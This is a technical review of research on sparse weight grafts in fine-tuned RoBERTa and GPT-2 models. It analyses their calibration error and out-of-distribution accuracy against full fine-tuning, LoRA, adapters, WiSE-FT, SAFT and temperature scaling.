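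This model is overconfident in both bins, so its ECE also equals its average confidence (89 percent) minus its accuracy (80 percent). For any model, average confidence and accuracy never differ by more than the ECE. A model that is always completely certain has an ECE equal to its error rate, and a model that is overconfident in every bin has an ECE no higher than its error rate.

### Results for RoBERTa-base and GPT-2 small

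Panigrahi and colleagues report the expected calibration error (ECE) of every fully fine-tuned model and its graft. The table gives their results for RoBERTa-base with grafts of at most 0.01 percent of the weights. All figures are percentages, and "cut" is the relative reduction in ECE.

| Task | Fine-tuned, 64-shot | Graft | Cut | Fine-tuned, 4096-shot | Graft | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
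| SST-2 | 9.7 | 7.8 | 20 | 7.4 | 3.1 | 58 |
| CR | 8.2 | 5.7 | 30 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 38 |
| MR | 22.9 | 10.8 | 53 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 83 |
| MPQA | 14.2 | 11.4 | 20 | 10.5 | 3.3 | 69 |
| TREC | 6.1 | 4.8 | 21 | – | – | – |
| AG News | 10.1 | 7.1 | 30 | 6.8 | 0.9 | 87 |
| Subj | 5.9 | 2.6 | 56 | 3.0 | about 1.2 | about 60 |
| *Single-sentence mean* | 11.0 | 7.2 | 35 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 67 |
| QNLI | 21.1 | 12.3 | 42 | 10.2 | 1.0 | 90 |
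| SNLI | 20.8 | 14.4 | 31 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 90 |
| MNLI | 29.5 | 20.4 | 31 | 14.8 | 1.5 | 90 |
| RTE | 31.0 | 21.5 | 31 | 20.2 | 8.5 | 58 |
| MRPC | 22.9 | 19.1 | 17 | 13.0 | 6.2 | 52 |
| QQP | 26.5 | 17.3 | 35 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 65 |
| *Two-sentence mean* | 25.3 | 17.5 | 31 | 13.2 | 3.6 | 73 |

The fully fine-tuned models have an ECE close to their error rate. On SST-2 with 4,096 examples per class, the model gets 7.7 percent of the reviews wrong and has an ECE of 7.4 percent. It therefore assigns a probability near 1 to almost every answer, including the wrong ones.

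In Panigrahi and colleagues' histograms of confidence on QNLI, the fine-tuned model gives most examples very high confidence, while the graft's confidence varies widely. The ECE figures imply a similar difference. The fine-tuned model is right on 88.0 percent of the questions, with an average confidence of about 98 percent. The graft is right on 84.7 percent, and its average confidence must be within about a point of that.

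Panigrahi and colleagues claim that grafts which lose less than 5 percent of the accuracy reduce ECE by 40 to 90 percent. In the 4096-shot setting, this is true for eleven of the twelve tasks, and CR falls just short at 38 percent. In the 64-shot setting, only MR, Subj and QNLI reach 40 percent, and the reduction for MRPC is 17 percent. The 64-shot grafts are still overconfident, and the one for MNLI has an ECE of 20.4, which is too high for anyone who needs to rely on its probabilities.

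One of those three 64-shot successes probably comes from a misprint. The fine-tuned model gets 15 percent of the MR reviews wrong, so if it is overconfident like the others, its ECE can't be much above 15, but the reported value is 22.9. MRPC has the same ECE and the same spread of 2.1 between training samples, so someone may have copied the value into the wrong row. Without MR, the single-sentence averages for 64 examples per class are 9.0 for the fine-tuned models and 6.6 for the grafts.

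GPT-2 small shows a similar pattern with grafts of up to 0.05 percent of the weights. In the 4096-shot setting, the average ECE falls from 6.1 to 2.9 on the single-sentence tasks and from 13.9 to 6.6 on the two-sentence tasks. The reductions range from 38 percent on RTE to 79 percent on SNLI. In the 64-shot setting, only three of the twelve grafts reduce ECE by at least 40 percent. The 64-shot graft for MNLI is right 42 percent of the time with an ECE of 30.7, so its average confidence is probably above 70 percent.

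Larger training sets improve the calibration of the fully fine-tuned model, but the graft stays ahead. With up to 50,000 examples per class, RoBERTa-base and its 0.03 percent grafts have the following ECEs:

| Task | Fine-tuned | Graft, 0.03% |
|---|---|---|
| Merged sentiment tasks | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| AG News | 6.1 | 0.8 |
| QNLI | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| SNLI | 5.1 | 1.4 |

### Weaknesses of ECE

Noise biases ECE upwards. Even a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy in each bin will differ slightly from its confidence by chance, and these differences add up instead of cancelling because the formula takes absolute values. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) demonstrates this for perfectly calibrated models and suggests reading the E in ECE as "estimated" rather than "expected". *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that a closely related measure based on squared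 gaps has the same kind of bias, which becomes negligible only if there are many more test examples than bins.

Sampling noise gives even a perfectly calibrated model a nonzero ECE. By a rough calculation with 15 bins and confidence spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent, such a model would have an ECE of about 1.2 on QNLI's usual evaluation set of about 5,400 examples. The graft's 1.0 is therefore about as low as the measure can go, and the graft may be almost perfectly calibrated on this task. RTE's public labelled evaluation set has only 277 examples, so the same calculation gives an ECE of about 5. If Panigrahi and colleagues used that set, more than half of the graft's 8.5 could be noise.

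In these comparisons, noise inflates the graft's measured calibration error more than the overconfident model's. Most of an overconfident model's predictions fall into the top bin, where accuracy is well below confidence, so chance differences mostly cancel and hardly inflate the total. A well-calibrated model has small gaps between accuracy and confidence, and noise adds to nearly every gap. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes an estimator that avoids this inflation by fitting the correction on one set of examples and measuring the error on another.

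A more serious problem is that ECE doesn't measure how informative the confidence is. On a task like QNLI, with two equally common answers, a model that guesses at random and always reports 50 percent confidence would have an ECE near zero. Binning can also hide errors, because an overconfident group and an underconfident group in the same bin offset each other. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, lists this loss of detail among ECE's flaws and describes alternatives with adaptive or smoothed bins.

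Panigrahi and colleagues report accuracy next to ECE, which rules out the trivial case of a well-calibrated but uninformative model. They do not report a measure that combines the two, such as the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer). On QNLI the graft is much better calibrated but 3.3 points less accurate, and a Brier score would show whether its probabilities are better overall.

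### Larger grafts and other small updates

Calibration gets worse as the graft grows. Panigrahi and colleagues compared grafts of several sizes with other methods that change few weights, all on RoBERTa-base with 4,096 examples per class. The table gives averages over SST-2, AG News, QNLI and QQP.

| Method | Size, share of weights | Mean accuracy or F1 | Mean ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graft | 0.01% | 86.1 | 2.2 |
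| Graft | 0.05% | 86.5 | 2.7 |
| Graft | 0.1% | 86.9 | 3.1 |
| Graft | 1% | 87.2 | 3.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 88.2 | 8.6 |
| BitFit | 0.1% | 88.2 | 7.2 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.05% | 88.2 | 7.3 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.4% | 88.5 | 8.9 |
| Adapters (Houlsby and colleagues) | 0.025% | 88.5 | 8.9 |
| Adapters (Houlsby and colleagues) | 1.6% | 88.7 | 9.8 |
| Adapters (Pfeiffer and colleagues) | 0.05% | 88.1 | 7.7 |

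A 1 percent graft is a hundred times as large as the smallest one, yet its ECE is only 1.4 points higher. Most of the miscalibration appears between 1 and 100 percent. For someone who wants reliable confidence estimates, the 1 percent graft looks like a reasonable compromise, since it loses one point of accuracy and removes more than half of the ECE.

The other small updates are hardly better calibrated than full fine-tuning. Rank-1 LoRA trains about as many parameters as a 0.05 percent graft copies, but its ECE is 7.3, compared with 2.7 for the graft. Panigrahi and colleagues conclude that the small number of changed weights is not the only reason the graft is well calibrated.

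The optimizer confounds that comparison and could account for part of the gap. Panigrahi and colleagues trained LoRA and the adapters with AdamW and the recipes from the original papers, whereas the grafts come from models trained with SGD. BitFit is a partial check, since they apparently trained it with SGD, their default, and its ECE is almost the same as that of rank-1 LoRA. SGD alone clearly does not produce good calibration, as the fully fine-tuned model also used it and has an ECE of 8.6. The comparison still needs LoRA trained with SGD.

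In later work on LoRA, too, a small update did not reliably improve calibration. *HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on RoBERTa-large. LoRA halved the ECE on QNLI from 7.2 to 3.6, with slightly better accuracy, and lowered it on MRPC from 11.1 to 8.8. But the ECE was higher with LoRA on SST-2 (4.6 against 3.5) and RTE (12.4 against 10.4).

*Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) also reports mixed results, for question answering with LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen models. Full fine-tuning had a lower ECE than LoRA on two of the four combinations of model and dataset, and a similar or higher ECE on the other two. All the ECEs were above 50 percent, so neither method gave usable probabilities. No published study appears to have measured the calibration of a sparse graft on a model of this size.

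### Why a graft might be better calibrated

Guo and colleagues offer an explanation of overconfidence that fits the grafting results well. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident. Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence c and is right on a share a of its training examples. Its average loss is

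−a × ln(c) − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

which is lowest when c equals a. A model that is right on 85 percent of its training examples does best with 85 percent confidence, because higher confidence would cost too much on the examples it gets wrong. If it is right on all of them, the loss keeps falling as c approaches 100 percent.

On QNLI in the 4096-shot setting, the fully fine-tuned model gets every training example right but only 88 percent of the test examples. Its confidence should therefore approach 100 percent, giving an ECE of up to 12. The observed ECE is 10.2. A sparse graft cannot fit the training set perfectly, and Panigrahi and colleagues report a gap of only about 1 point between training and test accuracy for grafts of some 5,000 weights. At that gap, a graft that is right on 85 percent of the test examples would be right on about 86 percent of the training examples, learn a confidence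 of about 86 percent, and have an ECE of about 1. The observed ECE is also about 1, though so close a match is partly luck because confidence varies from one example to the next.

This account also explains where the gains are small. With 64 examples per class, even a graft can fit the training set closely and become overconfident. Among the 4096-shot grafts, ECE is highest on RTE and MRPC for both RoBERTa and GPT-2, and neither dataset has enough training data to fill a 4096-shot set. ECE also rises with graft size, because larger grafts can fit more of the training data. The region stays well calibrated when Panigrahi and colleagues train it from scratch, as expected if its small size limits overfitting.

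LoRA and adapters of similar size are the main difficulty for this explanation. But their weights can take any value, while each weight in a graft can take only its pretrained or its fine-tuned value, so a graft is less flexible than its size suggests. Trojan and Gebala's results suggest that such restrictions help only sometimes. They tested networks that generate the LoRA matrices and found that keeping one matrix of each pair fixed at random values gave the best calibration with one type of generating network. With the other type, the same restriction raised the ECE from 11.6 to 13.0 on CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability, and from 3.7 to 4.7 on SST-2. It also lowered accuracy.

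Another explanation is that the graft stays close to the pretrained model. He, Chen and Zhu (2023) found in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* that pretrained models are well calibrated when they fill in blanks, even on unfamiliar kinds of text, but lose this calibration in fine-tuning. Methods that preserve more of the pretrained features improved calibration on three language tasks. The best method kept training on the fill-in-the-blank objective alongside the task, and it had the lowest ECE with competitive accuracy. A graft that leaves 99.99 percent of the weights at their pretrained values is an extreme form of the same approach.

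Yet closeness to the pretrained model is not enough for good calibration. Grafts of randomly chosen weights barely differ from the pretrained model, and Panigrahi and colleagues found that their ECE is 34.5 on QNLI and 36.2 on QQP. On QNLI, such a graft is right half of the time, with an average confidence of up to 85 percent. RoBERTa may be well calibrated when it predicts missing words in ordinary text, but this does not carry over to choosing between "Yes" and "No" on a task it cannot do. Grafts chosen by the FISH mask copy as few weights as the learned ones, but their ECE is 22.5 on QNLI and 8.5 on SST-2, where the fully fine-tuned model's is 7.4.

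Neither a small graft nor a network close to the pretrained one guarantees good calibration. Unlike the random and FISH masks, the learned mask comes from a search that minimises the loss on thousands of labelled examples, and that loss penalises confident mistakes. The search itself probably corrects much of the overconfidence, and the graft's limited size probably keeps the search from overfitting.

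Stopping fine-tuning earlier might have a similar effect. Guo and colleagues trained an image classifier whose test error fell from 29 to 27 percent late in training, while its probabilities got worse, as measured by log loss on the same test data. Panigrahi and colleagues don't report the ECE of a model saved before it fitted the whole training set, which would be a useful baseline for the graft.

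### The missing comparison with temperature scaling

The standard remedy for overconfidence is much simpler than grafting. Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, z_k for each label k, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one positive number, T:

probability of label k = e^(z_k / T) / (sum over all labels j of e^(z_j / T))

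A T above 1 makes the model less confident without changing which label has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on a validation set of labelled examples that the model did not train on.

In the earlier example, assuming two labels, a temperature of 1.7 would lower the confidences of 95 and 65 percent to 85 and 59 percent. Since the accuracies were 85 and 60 percent, the ECE would fall from 9 to about 0.2. Real models seldom fit so neatly, but Guo and colleagues found the method surprisingly effective. It lowered the ECE of an image classification network from 16.5 to 1.3, and that of a sentiment classifier on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2, from 6.6 to 1.8. The validation set for the sentiment classifier had only 872 sentences.

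Panigrahi and colleagues do not compare their grafts with temperature scaling. They argue that recalibrating a model to an ECE of ε requires at least on the order of 1/ε² held-out examples, which few-shot settings lack. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 400 examples for ε = 0.05, but a 64-shot training set for a two-class task has 128.

This is a fair reply for the 64-shot setting, but grafting brings its largest gains with 4,096 examples per class, and a developer with 8,192 labelled examples could easily hold out 400 of them. In the experiment with up to 50,000 examples per class, Panigrahi and colleagues set aside 5 percent of the training data to tune the training settings, and Guo and colleagues point out that examples held out for such tuning can also be used to choose T. Until someone makes the comparison, it is reasonable to expect temperature scaling to achieve much of the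 graft's improvement in calibration in these larger settings, without the loss of 3.3 points of accuracy on QNLI.

Recent studies of calibration after fine-tuning routinely include temperature scaling as a baseline. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025), for instance, compares it with dropout and with ensembles of three models, for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Temperature scaling does not always improve calibration. *C-LoRA* (2025), which describes a variant of LoRA with built-in uncertainty estimates, reports that temperature scaling lowered the method's ECE from 7.2 to 4.0 on a small set of WinoGrande common-sense questions but raised it from 4.0 to 6.3 on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that temperature scaling reduced the overconfidence of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on the same WinoGrande set, though less than its own method, which learns a probability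 distribution over the LoRA weights.

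## Accuracy on data unlike the training data

A model can score well on test data from the same source as its training data partly by learning patterns specific to that source. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also trained RoBERTa-base on one dataset and scored it, with no further training, on another that poses a similar question. Researchers call accuracy on the original source in-distribution and accuracy on a different one out-of-distribution (OOD). The grafted model beat the fully fine-tuned model by a wide margin on some OOD tests and made almost no difference on others. The figures below are for 4,096 training examples per class. They report no OOD scores for GPT-2 small.

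### Small and large shifts

SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews, IMDb of whole film reviews, and Yelp of customers' reviews of businesses, so a model trained on SST-2 has to make the same judgement about similar writing in all three. MNLI and SNLI are also close, since the task in both is to decide whether one sentence implies another. On pairs such as SST-2 to IMDb and MNLI to SNLI, Panigrahi and colleagues find that the fully fine-tuned model transfers well enough and that grafting adds little or nothing. The graft for SST-2 scores 89.5 on Yelp and 81.5 on IMDb, while BitFit, which trains only the biases, scores 89.0 and 81.3.

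"Small" here means the datasets look alike, but accuracy can still drop considerably. The same graft scores 92.4 on SST-2 and 11 points lower on IMDb.

For the larger shifts, the training data is either MPQA, whose sentences come from news articles, or QNLI, which pairs a question with a sentence that may answer it. The table gives mean scores and their spread across training samples.

| Trained on | Tested on | Fully fine-tuned | Graft, 0.01% | Gain |
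|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPQA | Yelp | 74.2 ± 2.3 | 83.7 ± 0.7 | 9.5 |
| MPQA | SST-2 | 77.6 ± 4.9 | 84.6 ± 0.6 | 7.0 |
| QNLI | MNLI, two labels | 65.7 ± 2.6 | 71.8 ± 1.8 | 6.1 |
| QNLI | SNLI, two labels | 62.1 ± 5.7 | 80.1 ± 2.9 | 18.0 |

Every gain is at least three times its standard error, given five training samples per setting and if the spreads are standard deviations. The graft's scores also vary less between samples. In one of the large-shift tests, the gap between the two models widened with more training examples.

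MNLI and SNLI normally have three answers, but QNLI has only two. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore drop the examples labelled "neutral", leaving those where the first sentence implies or contradicts the second. Guessing would score about 50 on this easier version, so the graft's 80.1 can't be compared with the three-way SNLI scores given earlier.

Panigrahi and colleagues do not report the pretrained model's accuracy on these tests, so it is hard to tell how much of the training carried over. For SST-2, the random graft, which scores 77.8, can again stand in for the pretrained model. If the MPQA test used the same prompt, full fine-tuning on MPQA left the model no better at judging film reviews than before training, while the graft gained almost 7 points, nearly half of what fine-tuning on SST-2 itself adds.

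The fully fine-tuned model contains every change in the graft, so the difference in accuracy between them must come from changes to the other 99.99 percent of the weights. When the model is fine-tuned on MPQA, those changes raise accuracy on MPQA by 0.8 points but lower it on SST-2 by 7.0 points. When it is fine-tuned on QNLI, they raise accuracy on QNLI by 3.3 points but lower it on SNLI by 18.0 points.

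### Graft size, and other small updates

The loss in OOD accuracy grows with the size of the graft. The next table shows the average in-distribution score on MPQA and QNLI, and the average OOD score on the four tests above.

| Method | Size, share of weights | Mean in-distribution | Mean OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graft | 0.01% | 86.4 | 80.1 |
| Graft | 0.05% | 87.4 | 78.9 |
| Graft | 0.1% | 87.3 | 78.2 |
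| Graft | 1% | 87.7 | 76.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 88.5 | 69.9 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.05% | 88.3 | 64.9 |
| LoRA, rank 2 | 0.1% | 88.3 | 62.1 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.4% | 88.4 | 74.1 |
| Adapters (Houlsby and colleagues) | 0.025% | 88.4 | 68.2 |
| Adapters (Houlsby and colleagues) | 0.4% | 88.3 | 71.1 |
| Adapters (Pfeiffer and colleagues) | 0.025% | 88.3 | 66.0 |
| Adapters (Pfeiffer and colleagues) | 1.6% | 88.1 | 71.7 |

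Increasing the graft from 0.01 percent to 1 percent of the weights raises in-distribution accuracy by 1.3 points and lowers out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy by 3.4 points. Going from the 1 percent graft to the full model adds another 0.8 points in-distribution and lowers OOD accuracy by another 6.8. The change from one graft size to the next is often within the spread, but the score falls at every step on all four OOD tests.

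LoRA and the adapters mostly show the opposite trend, with larger versions doing better OOD. Rank-1 LoRA scores 14 points lower OOD than a graft of the same size and 5 points lower than full fine-tuning, so training few parameters evidently does not protect a model against a shift in the data. Rank-8 LoRA beats full fine-tuning. It matches the smallest graft on MPQA to Yelp (83.9 against 83.7) but is far behind it on QNLI to SNLI, at 68.5.

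As with calibration, the optimizer could explain part of the difference, since LoRA and the adapters used AdamW. Evidence from image models suggests it explains little. In *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned seven pretrained image models on five datasets whose OOD images differ from the training images in a known way. In one dataset, the bears are black bears and sloth bears in the training images, but brown bears and polar bears in the OOD images. Average OOD accuracy was 76.0% with AdamW and 72.0% with SGD.

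In the models where SGD did badly, the first layer had much larger gradients than the rest, so SGD changed it too much. When Kumar and colleagues froze that layer, the two optimizers scored about the same, with SGD rising to 76.7 and AdamW to 76.5. All the RoBERTa models in the table above already have frozen embeddings, the equivalent layer, so AdamW is unlikely to be the cause of LoRA's low scores, although an image result may not carry over to RoBERTa.

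BitFit is again a partial check on the optimizer. Trained on QNLI, it scores 60.5 ± 4.9 on two-label MNLI and 57.4 ± 8.0 on two-label SNLI. Both scores are lower than with full fine-tuning, and the second is not far above guessing. Retraining the graft's own region from the pretrained values also loses part of the out-of-distribution gain.

### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) had already found a similar trade-off in image models. Their paper, *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only a new final layer. Across ten pairs of datasets, fine-tuning had higher average accuracy than linear probing in-distribution (85 percent versus 83) but lower average accuracy out-of-distribution (59 percent versus 66).

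They explain that fine-tuning changes how the network processes inputs like the training data but leaves its processing of other inputs roughly unchanged, so it no longer handles the two kinds of input consistently. They prove this for a two-layer linear network, and an invented example shows the mechanism. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, a and b, and the correct output is 2a + 2b. The pretrained network computes the feature a + b, and a final layer multiplies it by 1. In the training data, b is always zero.

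Linear probing raises the final multiplier from 1 to 2. The output becomes 2a + 2b, which is correct for every input, including those where b is not zero.

Fine-tuning adjusts the multiplier and the feature's weight on a at the same time. Both start at 1 and receive equal gradients, so they grow together until each is about 1.41 and their product is 2. The weight on b stays at 1 because b is always zero in the training data, so the weight gets no gradient. The output is then 1.41 × (1.41a + b), or 2a + 1.41b. The model makes no errors on the training data, but its output is too low by 0.59 for every unit of b.

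Stopping early does not solve the problem. The multiplier never rises above 1.41, so b never gets its correct weight of 2 in the output. Kumar and colleagues found the same in real networks. When the pretrained features were good and the shift was large, fine-tuning did not match linear probing on out-of-distribution data at any point in training. Fine-tuning did better than probing when the features were poorer or the datasets were very close, such as CIFAR-10 and a re-collected version of it. This fits the grafting results, where the fully fine-tuned model has trouble only on the larger shifts.

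Freezing RoBERTa's output layer means that no random new layer disturbs the rest of the network, but distortion can still occur. With the multiplier fixed at 1 in the example, fine-tuning would reach 2a + b, which fits the training data but is no better on b than the pretrained network. The fully fine-tuned MPQA model slightly resembles this case, since it classifies film reviews about as accurately as the pretrained model does, but one cannot infer the mechanism from a single score.

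### Mixing the two models instead of choosing weights

The best-known remedy for lost robustness is WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning, which Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, introduced for image models such as CLIP. It averages the pretrained and fine-tuned weights:

θ = (1 − α) × θ_pre + α × θ_ft

WiSE-FT's mixing coefficient α, which lies between 0 and 1, is equivalent to a grafting mask in which every entry equals α. WiSE-FT therefore applies the same fraction of the fine-tuning change to every weight, while a graft applies the full change to only a few.

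Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a useless model. It works here because the fine-tuned model started from the pretrained one, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. Wortsman and colleagues recommend setting α to 0.5 when nothing is known about the data the model will face. At that setting, a CLIP model beat earlier methods by 4 to 6 points on five shifted versions of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and gained 1.6 points on ImageNet itself. On six other shifts it beat the fine-tuned model by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lost at most 0.3 points on data like the training data.

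Panigrahi and colleagues compared grafting with WiSE-FT on RoBERTa-base by plotting in-distribution against out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. On the inference pair, which, judging by the numbers, is probably QNLI to SNLI, WiSE-FT's best point was 80.5 in-distribution and 79.6 OOD, and grafting's was 84.2 and 80.0. Grafting was therefore almost 4 points more accurate on the original task at about the same OOD accuracy. On a sentiment pair, WiSE-FT did better.

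One can also apply WiSE-FT to the graft by moving only the selected weights part of the way to their fine-tuned values. On the sentiment pair, this combination was competitive with WiSE-FT. Grafting and WiSE-FT each won once, so these results give no reason to expect either to be better on a new task. WiSE-FT takes much less compute because it needs no mask search. But finding its best α for a particular shift takes labelled data from the new source, as does choosing the best graft size.

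Wortsman and colleagues also found that small changes in the training settings can substantially alter a fine-tuned model's OOD accuracy, and that the best settings can't be identified from in-distribution accuracy. Higher learning rates can greatly reduce OOD accuracy. If Panigrahi and colleagues had fine-tuned more gently, their model might have lost less accuracy on MNLI and SNLI, leaving less for the graft to recover.

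*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies WiSE-FT to larger language models, such as Gemma-2-2B, after supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to reasoning problems. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the averaged model was more likely than the fine-tuned one to find a correct answer in several attempts. Reinforcement learning that started from the averaged model also reached higher accuracy with less data.

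### Training a few selected weights in other models

In *SAFT*, Nguyen, Uhlich and colleagues (2024) tested whether changing few weights improves accuracy on out-of-distribution data in other models. Their method averages each weight's loss gradient over the training data, selects the 0.1 percent of weights with the largest averages, positive or negative, and trains only those. Unlike the FISH mask, SAFT doesn't square the gradients, so positive and negative ones cancel. Grafting copies the selected weights from a finished fine-tuned model instead of training them.

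On CLIP, trained with 16 images for each ImageNet class and tested on four shifted versions, the results were as follows.

| Method | ImageNet | Mean of four shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | 66.7 | 57.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 71.6 | 56.2 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 71.7 | 54.1 |
| Random 0.1% of weights | 68.8 | 58.4 |
| LoRA | 72.7 | 60.5 |
| WiSE-FT | 73.9 | 60.6 |
| SAFT, 0.1% | 72.7 | 61.3 |

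On the shifted data, full fine-tuning scored below the pretrained model, while SAFT scored 4 points above it. Training a random 0.1 percent of the weights also beat full fine-tuning there, so part of the benefit comes from changing fewer weights. The rest depends on the choice of weights, as Nguyen and colleagues also conclude. Selecting more weights to train raised accuracy on ImageNet and lowered it on the shifted versions, as with grafts.

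SAFT and LoRA both used far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning here, and both did well OOD, whereas rank-1 LoRA did badly on RoBERTa-base. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues found that probing first and then fine-tuning, the remedy that follows from the distortion theory, gained 10 points over ordinary fine-tuning, but it was the worst method in this study. OOD results, including those for grafts, transfer poorly between settings.

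Nguyen and colleagues also tried interpolating between SAFT's weights and the pretrained ones, but saw no improvement. This may be because SAFT changes the model so little that interpolation has nothing left to undo.

The gains on language models were smaller. Nguyen and colleagues tested DeBERTa-large on named entities and T5-large on the other four tasks. Each OOD score is a mean over three datasets.

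| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | SAFT, 0.025–0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in text | 54.6 | 56.6 | 56.5 |
| Sentiment | 56.2 | 57.7 | 58.3 |
| Toxic comments | 65.2 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| Inference between sentences | 46.2 | 46.8 | 48.2 |
| Question answering | 50.9 | 52.0 | 52.4 |

SAFT gains 1.4 to 2.1 points over full fine-tuning, compared with an average of 10 for the RoBERTa grafts. SAFT's gains are probably slightly overstated, because Nguyen and colleagues report the best out-of-distribution result for each task, and the number of trained weights varies between tasks.

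The averages also combine very different results from individual datasets. On the three inference datasets, SAFT scores 18.7 points higher than full fine-tuning on one and 6.9 and 5.8 points lower on the other two. On the first, full fine-tuning scored 38.8, below the pretrained model's 45.7. Changing few weights seems to help most where full fine-tuning makes the pretrained model less accurate.

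*Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* reports a related result for Llama-3.1-8B. Training a selected part of the network on twelve languages changed the model's average score on tests of general knowledge and common sense only from 63.1 to 63.0. Full fine-tuning lowered these scores substantially without improving performance in the target languages, and LoRA and training randomly selected neurons both caused some loss of general ability. These tests measure how much the model forgets, not whether a skill learned on one dataset works on another.

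### A core skill, or a smaller step from the pretrained model

Panigrahi and colleagues think the OOD results suggest that the graft captures the "core" of a skill and leaves out what fine-tuning learned about the particular dataset. In an experiment that fits this idea, they saved the model at many points during fine-tuning and chose the version where training and test accuracy began to diverge, roughly when a model starts to memorise. They learned masks for that version, using its own predictions as the labels, and applied the same masks to every saved version. The grafts' accuracy rose with the full model's early in training and levelled off sooner. Apparently, the selected weights acquire most of their useful change early, and later improvement on the training data comes largely from changes to other weights.

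But this experiment used test data from the same source as the training data, so it cannot show that it is the later changes that reduce accuracy on unfamiliar data. One could check by testing grafts made from saved versions of the model on SNLI or Yelp.

The alternative explanation is that a graft does well because it stays close to the pretrained model. WiSE-FT supports this, since it reaches the same OOD accuracy on the inference pair without selecting any weights. The graft's weights are much closer to the pretrained model's than WiSE-FT's are. If every weight had moved equally far in fine-tuning, WiSE-FT with α at 0.5 would be half as far from the pretrained model as the fine-tuned model is, and a 0.01 percent graft would be a hundredth as far. The graft's actual distance is probably greater, because many of its weights are among those that moved most.

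BitFit and rank-1 LoRA also train few parameters, yet they do badly OOD. Their poor results don't rule out closeness to the pretrained model as the explanation, because a model with few trained parameters can still end up far from the pretrained one. A bias can move a long way during training, and even a rank-1 LoRA update changes whole matrices. Panigrahi and colleagues don't report how far any of these models ended up from the pretrained one.

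As with calibration, closeness to the pretrained model cannot fully explain accuracy on unfamiliar data, because a random graft is the closest of all and barely beats guessing on QNLI. The model needs some of the changes that fine-tuning made. It is unclear whether the search finds changes that generalise better than an equal amount of the average change would. The only direct evidence is the comparison with WiSE-FT, where selection gained nearly 4 in-distribution points on one pair and was a disadvantage on the other.

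The existing results show that, on the four large shifts, most of the changes fine-tuning made to RoBERTa-base hurt its accuracy on the new data, and undoing nearly all of them improves it. They don't show that the remaining changes are a purer form of the skill. It would help to know what kind of errors the fully fine-tuned model makes on SNLI. If it mostly answers "Yes" too often, or "No" too often, shifting its decision threshold might recover many of the 18 points without grafting or averaging.

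## Training only the selected weights

The weights in a graft got their values from a training run that updated all 85 million trainable weights of RoBERTa-base. Panigrahi and colleagues also tried graft retraining, in which they reset the selected weights to their pretrained values and trained them again with the rest of the network frozen. This resembles BitFit, except that an earlier full fine-tune and a mask search determine which weights to train.

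### Accuracy and calibration on the original task

The table compares the retrained region with the plain graft and the fully fine-tuned model. All results are for RoBERTa-base with 4,096 examples per class and regions of 0.01 percent of the weights. Scores are accuracy, except for QQP, where they are F1.

| Task | Fine-tuned | Graft | Retrained region | ECE, fine-tuned | ECE, graft | ECE, retrained region |
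|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.2 | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| AG News | 92.7 | 91.1 | 91.2 | 6.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| QNLI | 88.0 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 10.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| QQP | 79.6 | 76.3 | 78.1 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 4.3 |

Retraining only the selected weights makes no real difference on the single-sentence tasks but adds 2.7 points on QNLI and 1.8 on QQP. On QNLI, the share of the fine-tuning gain recovered rises from 91 to 98 percent. The four-task average is 87.2, the same as for a plain graft a hundred times larger, so the small region can perform better than it does with its copied values. In the full fine-tune, other weights evidently contributed some of that performance.

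Calibration error (ECE) stays low but rises slightly on every task, as one would expect if the retrained weights fit the training data a little more closely.

### Random weights can also learn a task

Panigrahi and colleagues conclude that the region forms a trainable sub-network and is "fundamentally suited to the task". High accuracy after retraining is weak evidence for this, because retraining randomly chosen weights can give almost the same accuracy.

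In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, Xu and Zhang (2024) trained random selections of weights in the attention query and value matrices of OPT, a family of language models. They used 1,000 training examples per task and averaged the scores over eleven tasks.

| Weights trained | OPT-125m | OPT-1.3b | OPT-13b |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.4 | 70.2 | 75.8 |
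| Random 0.1% | 62.1 | 70.9 | 75.8 |
| Random 0.01% | 60.6 | 70.3 | 76.1 |
| Random 0.001% | 57.0 | 66.7 | 75.2 |

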